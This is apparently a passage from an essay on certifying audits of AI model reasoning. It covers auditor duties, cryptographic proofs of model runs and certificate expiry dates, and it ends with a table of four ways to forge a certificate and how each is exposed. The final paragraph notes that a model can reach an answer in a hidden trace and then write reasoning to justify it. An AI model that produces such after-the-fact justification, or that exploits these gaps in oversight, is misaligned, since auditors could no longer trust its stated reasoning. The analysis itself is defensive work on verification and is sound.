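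*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets out a scale of AI Assurance Levels and lists "deep, secure, and timely access" among the elements of a rigorous audit. It also discusses the risks of letting the audited company pay the auditor.

Several developers will soon have to make these choices. On 3 December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. Semafor calls the wider accord nonbinding, in a passage quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The terms Reuters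 reports include no minimum level of access and no duty to publish results, so a developer could meet the deadline without its auditor producing anything an outsider can check.

If these auditors issue certificates for reasoning audits, they should accept at least four duties:

- List the models, traces and tools they could use, the dates, and anything the developer refused to provide.
- Run the hashed weights themselves instead of accepting outputs from the developer.
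- Seal the records before showing the developer any results, and keep them for a second auditor.
- Disclose who paid for the audit and whether the developer could edit or delay the certificate.

### With public proofs

A verifier who receives a cryptographic proof of each run does not need an account or a confidentiality agreement. With FlashProve-Next, Song's system for closed models, anyone can check a reply on an ordinary processor, using the request, the visible reply, the proof and the published commitment to the model.

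The proofs also stop a host from reusing one reply for every repeat. Otherwise, a host could save money by computing one reply to the Alex prompt and returning it ten times, which would make the model look perfectly consistent. FlashProve-Next includes a fresh number from the customer in each request, so an old reply doesn't match a new request.

However, the Alex certificate would have to change to fit the system. Song's first version doesn't cover sampling settings chosen by the user, so the auditor couldn't specify temperature 0 and would have to accept the host's committed rule. The system also doesn't prove that information from outside tools is true. If a medical model looked up a drug's dose online, the proof could show that the model used the text it received, but not that the dose was right.

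The internal evidence field stays empty because FlashProve-Next proves ordinary replies, not runs in which an auditor has replaced activations. Any hidden trace also stays hidden, so the claim can only be about visible text.

The cost of a proof depends on how much of each run it covers. Solberg's full proofs for open models cost 6.4 cents per run, which would come to $3.39 for the Alex audit, about $115 for the medical audit with three repeats, and about $385 for the medical audit with ten. FlashProve-Next would need about 6.6 hours of GPU time for the 53 Alex runs on a very small model, and would still miss a single forged word. None of these figures applies to GPT-4o, because OpenAI would first have to publish a commitment to its weights.

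### Certificates that outlive their models

Anthropic withdrew Claude Sonnet 4 before the corrected runs, so Nakamura could retract the faulty finding about that model but couldn't replace it.

Anthropic retired that model on 15 June 2026 and its substitute, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 30 November 2026. OpenAI plans to shut down the GPT-4o snapshot on 14 January 2027. After that, a verifier can still recompute every verdict in Nakamura's release from the stored files, but can't rerun any of the prompts through the developers' standard interfaces.

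A certificate therefore needs two end dates. One is the last day a verifier can rerun the probes, which is 13 January 2027 for the Alex certificate. The auditor should take this date from the developer's current list, because a developer may give less notice than its general policy promises. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires less, but it announced the GPT-4o shutdown only three months ahead. Anthropic promises 60 days for public models.

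The other date is when the claim stops applying to the product because the developer has changed the weights, hidden instructions or settings. The sample clinical card from Koomullil expires 24 hours after issue. A fixed period makes sense for a patient's test results, but a developer might change a model within hours or leave it alone for a year. FlashProve-Next would give a more exact signal, because its commitment covers the weights and hidden instructions, and Song treats each update to the commitment as public information.

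A retired model may become available again. Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights for the long term and hopes to make past models available again. OpenAI may offer some customers dedicated capacity after a shutdown. Including a hash of the model's weights in the certificate would let a later verifier confirm that a restored model is the one the auditor tested. For a closed model, only the developer or an auditor with confidential access can compute that hash, and they should do so while the model is in service.

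### Four forgeries

Someone could fake a certificate by editing an output, choosing convenient premises, substituting another model or writing a proof after the answer. The table lists the field that would expose each forgery.

| Forgery | Public interface only | Confidential access | Public proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited output | Commitments, if the host signs each reply | Commitments, if a second auditor can rerun the sealed records | Commitments, if the proof covers every token |
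| Chosen premises | Derivation; probe rule and seed | The same | The same |
| Substituted model | None | Model and settings, through the hash of the weights | Commitments |
| Proof written afterwards | None | Internal evidence, but only for steps the model wrote | None |

Suppose GPT-4o wrote "Alex is a tumpus" in all ten altered runs despite the change to P2, and the auditor changed each answer to "Alex is a glumpus" before hashing the files. Signed replies from OpenAI would expose the edit. Without them, no field in the certificate would, but a verifier can rerun the prompt while the model is still available. If GPT-4o really wrote "glumpus" 90% of the time, the chance of seeing it five times or fewer in ten new runs would be about 0.16%. Getting no "glumpus" answers would show that something is wrong, but not whether the auditor edited the files or the host changed the model.

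An auditor who chooses which premises to test can mislead without falsifying anything. If S1 doesn't respond to a local change in P1, the auditor could leave P1 out, but the verifier would notice the omission because their own derivation shows that S1 needs P1. The auditor might instead test P1 only with consistent substitution, which can't detect the dependence, and report the dependence as undetectable. The probe rule exposes this by requiring all three kinds of change for every premise. The public seed prevents the auditor from picking a convenient puzzle after seeing the results. In a medical audit, the protection is only as good as the list of premises the verifier fixed in advance.

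An auditor with only the public interface must trust the host's claim that the named model answered, though the host could have sent the requests to a stronger one. An auditor who runs the weights can record their hash, but this shows only which model the auditor tested, and customers may be using another. Proofs can show whether customers are using the tested model if customers also receive them, because a hospital can then compare the commitment on its own replies with the one in the certificate.

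The last forgery can succeed even when every entry in the file is accurate. The auditor writes a valid Lean proof after the run and presents it as the model's reasoning. Timestamps can show that the proof came after the run, but that doesn't establish forgery, because an honest auditor might also publish a proof then. Since the proof is valid and only its label is false, the certificate should present it just as evidence of what the premises entail.

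The model can do the same thing without the auditor's help, by reaching an answer in its hidden trace and then writing S1 and S2 to justify it. An auditor with confidential access can test for this by patching S1. If the answer stays the same, and controls show that the patch works, S1 probably played no part in producing the answer.
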